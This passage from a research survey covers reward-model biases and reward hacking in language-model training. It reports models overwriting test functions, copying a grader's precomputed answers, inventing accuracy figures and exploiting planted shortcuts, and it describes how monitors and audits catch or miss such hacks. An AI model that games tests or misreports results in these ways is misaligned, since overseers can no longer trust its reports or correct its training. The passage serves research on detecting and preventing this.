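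The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure". Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the correct option. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of the questions that they otherwise got right. All five models' rewards also correlated weakly, positively or negatively, with how typical the text was of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37 in one case. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, likewise found that reward models are better at judging style than factual knowledge.

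### Correcting a bias without retraining

A reward model first turns a text into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer typically computes the reward as a weighted sum, w·h. To correct a length bias, Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose answers and over concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to unit length. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every text:

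h′ = h − (p·h)p, which changes the reward by −(p·h)(w·p).

Suppose w·p is −0.5, and p·h is 6 for a verbose answer and 2 for a concise one. The direction contributes −3 to the reward of the verbose answer and −1 to that of the concise one, so verbosity lowers the reward by two points. Removing the direction removes this difference. The result is the old reward plus a correction, as in the repair algorithm of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but this method doesn't require anyone to train a new network or compare runs.

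The researchers found p using about 500 examples from each of three question sets, 1,172 from a fourth, and, for open-ended chat, responses to 293 prompts. No one labelled any of these examples for this purpose, and people only chose which bias to look for. The question sets came with correct answers, and simple templates or another language model produced the hedged and verbose versions.

The correction brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero and made some models less sensitive to the order of options. Applying the length, order and hedging corrections together lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction failed for sycophancy, because the direction for agreeing with the user also carries useful information. On mathematics questions, it cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with users who suggested the correct answer from 96%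 to 28%, while agreement with mistaken users rose from 76% to 89%.

There is less evidence that the correction improves a language model's output. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether the model would learn to exploit another bias.

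### A test suite that the model can overwrite

An open-source environment built on LeetCode programming problems shows how a programmed reward can fail. The small language model Qwen3-4B writes a solution, and the environment checks it by calling a function named run_tests. A solution can define its own run_tests, which then replaces the real one. The prompt mentions run_tests in passing but doesn't explain that a solution can replace it. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns 0.5.

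Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to new problems passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests. Some replacements returned without testing anything, and others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement.

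The environment's developers tried several remedies, usually in three training runs each. One remedy subtracted 3 points from every answer that a monitor flagged as a hack. The table shows how this penalty worked with four monitors.

| Source of the flags | Accuracy during training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| The real tests, run on every answer | 100% | About 0% |
| The real tests, with a tenth of the verdicts reversed | 90% | 15% on average (one run of three learned to hack) |
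| A probe, trained on labelled examples to read the model's internal activations | 80% | 0% |
| Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge | About 50% | Largely prevented, but the model learned less about coding |

Leaving flagged answers out of training was less reliable than penalising them. Two of the three runs that did this with the judge learned to hack. A remedy that needs no labels is to tell the model during training that the user wants it to exploit the tests, and to drop this instruction afterwards. Its results varied widely from run to run.

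The 3-point penalty failed at 90% accuracy because a hack still earned more on average than an honest failure. A hack earns 3.5 points if it escapes the monitor and 0.5, the same as an honest failure, if the monitor catches it, so the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A 4-point penalty would lower that average to −0.1. In general, if the monitor catches a fraction q of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 3/q to make hacking worse than honest failure. But a larger penalty does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake. The probe worked with a 3-point penalty despite its lower accuracy, perhaps because it also reacted to early signs of hacking.

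If a monitor catches 30% of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 10. In one experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the language model trained. An improved probe reduced hacking only slightly, while an improved language-model judge stopped it completely. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, monitors that read a model's written reasoning flagged only 18% of hacking outputs on average.

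None of the remedies used human review, but several relied on people who already knew the loophole. The judge's instructions listed the likely tricks, and the probe learned from answers by models that had already learned to hack. When a loophole is unfamiliar, somebody has to find the first example. A person would have to read about 1,100 random answers from the untrained model, on average, to see one attempt, but only one or two from the fully trained model. Repair methods for control tasks show people the trained agent's behaviour for the same reason.

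### Spending a limited number of checks

Running the real tests on every answer may be too expensive, especially if a reliable check requires a person. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to check when the budget covers only some of them. They used the LeetCode environment and another called Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target.

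The approach depends on how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers (16 in the LeetCode runs). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are hacks that earn 3.5 points and the other 12 are honest failures that earn 0.5. The average is 1.25, so before any division each hack has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure −0.75. If a checker catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every answer has the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the hacks get −2.5 instead, the average becomes −0.25. Each hack has an advantage of −2.25 and each failure +0.75, so training discourages hacking as strongly as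 it would have encouraged it without the checker.

The choice of group matters too. If k of K answers pass the weak test and the rest fail with the same reward, the normalised advantage of an unchecked hack is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

In a group of 16 answers, a hack's normalized advantage (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) is 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. An unchecked hack therefore does the most damage where few answers pass, so Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first.

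The experiments started from a partly trained model that hacked in 24% of its answers, and a third of the passing answers were checked at each step. Checking the groups with the fewest passes brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, hacking stayed at 36% to 52% when groups were checked in random order, and at 46% to 56% when single answers were checked at random. The targeted method also needed about half as many checks, because the number of passing answers fell as hacking disappeared. In Countdown-Code, it used 28% of the checks that a full audit needed, and the trained models' accuracy on new problems was within about two points of that of models trained with the full audit.

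A program could easily handle these budgets, but they are large for a person. Each LeetCode step produced 256 answers, so checking a third of the passing ones meant at most 84 checks per step, or about 3,400 over the 40 steps. At two minutes each, these would take a person more than 110 hours. The analysis also assumes that the checker is reliable, which is easier to guarantee for a full test suite than for a human reviewer, who may get tired.

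Estimating only how common hacking is can take fewer answers. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for correcting AI judges' labels with a randomised sample of human labels. In simulations with about 10,000 items and 500 to 1,500 human labels, the estimates remained valid even when all the judges failed together on 8% of the items. The method has not yet been tried on reward hacking. It depends on random selection, so checks that always go to the groups with the fewest passes would not provide a suitable sample.

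### Agents that use tools

An agent that can run commands and edit files has more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as searching logs or training a classifier, and used fixed rules to detect exploits in the record of each run. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, with the two Claude models reaching 1.2% and 1.8%. Protecting the grader's files and checking each step more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the agents succeeded. When a loophole is this easy to close, fixing it takes less work than labelling its effects.

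Thaman checked the detection rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of only 50, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged runs with exploits is 5.8%. This limit is nearly as high as the 6.5% that the rules detected, so a person would have to read several hundred unflagged runs to show that the rules miss few exploits.

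*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a far higher rate. Its machine-learning tasks contain planted shortcuts, which seven leading agents exploited in 57.1% of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Since the two benchmarks differ in tasks and models, neither figure is strong evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

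Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested how well language models can detect hacks by reading transcripts. They combined 11 public datasets and ran six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples. The best model scored 0.962 on AUROC, the measure Pan and colleagues used for their anomaly detectors. It classified 93% of examples correctly and wrongly flagged 3.5% of those without hacks.

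A detector like this could greatly reduce the number of transcripts a person has to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks, and the detector catches 90 of them while flagging 3.5% of the clean ones. A person would then find those 90 hacks by reading about 440 transcripts. On long transcripts of agents using tools, however, the share of hacks that the four strongest detectors with full results caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than elsewhere. With a drop that large, the reviewer would find fewer than two thirds of the hacks.

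### Could people repair these rewards with comparisons?

The repair algorithm needs a reference policy to compare with the trained agent. For a language model, the obvious choice is the same model before reinforcement learning. Developers usually keep a copy, since many already penalise the trained model for departing from it. In the LeetCode environment, it would be a good reference because it almost never hacks. But it solves only about 12% of the test problems, so most comparisons would pair a hack with an honest failure. A reviewer would have to see that the honest failure is better, even though neither program works. The algorithm's loss would then correctly lower the reward for the hack and leave the reward for the honest failure unchanged.

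Some of the remedies above already use a repaired reward, r_proxy + g, where g is −3 for flagged answers and zero for the rest. In reward repair, g would instead have to be learned from comparisons. In the tomato grid, g had to correct the reward for only one cell, but here it would have to detect many kinds of cheating in programs outside its training data, so learning g amounts to training a monitor. The published experiments don't show how many comparisons that would take.

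It is less certain that people can give the right answers. A programmer who reads a short LeetCode solution can see that it replaces the tests. But in one of Thaman's tasks, an agent invented plausible accuracy figures for a classifier it had never trained. Someone who compared only the final reports might well choose the invented one, and so confirm the error in the reward. They would have to read the record of the run to notice the fraud, and honest solutions to these tasks typically took 12 to 23 tool calls. Training can also make judging harder. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback become more persuasive, so people accept more of their wrong answers.

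As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which people compare a hacking language model with its earlier version and a program uses their answers to repair the reward. The closest attempt is *IR³* (2026), which uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward that a trained language model appears to optimize. It infers this reward from the model's behaviour, not from a person's judgment of that behaviour, and splits it into a clean part and a hacking part. *IR³* then proposes four ways to retrain the model, such as rewarding only the clean part or subtracting the hacking part as a penalty.
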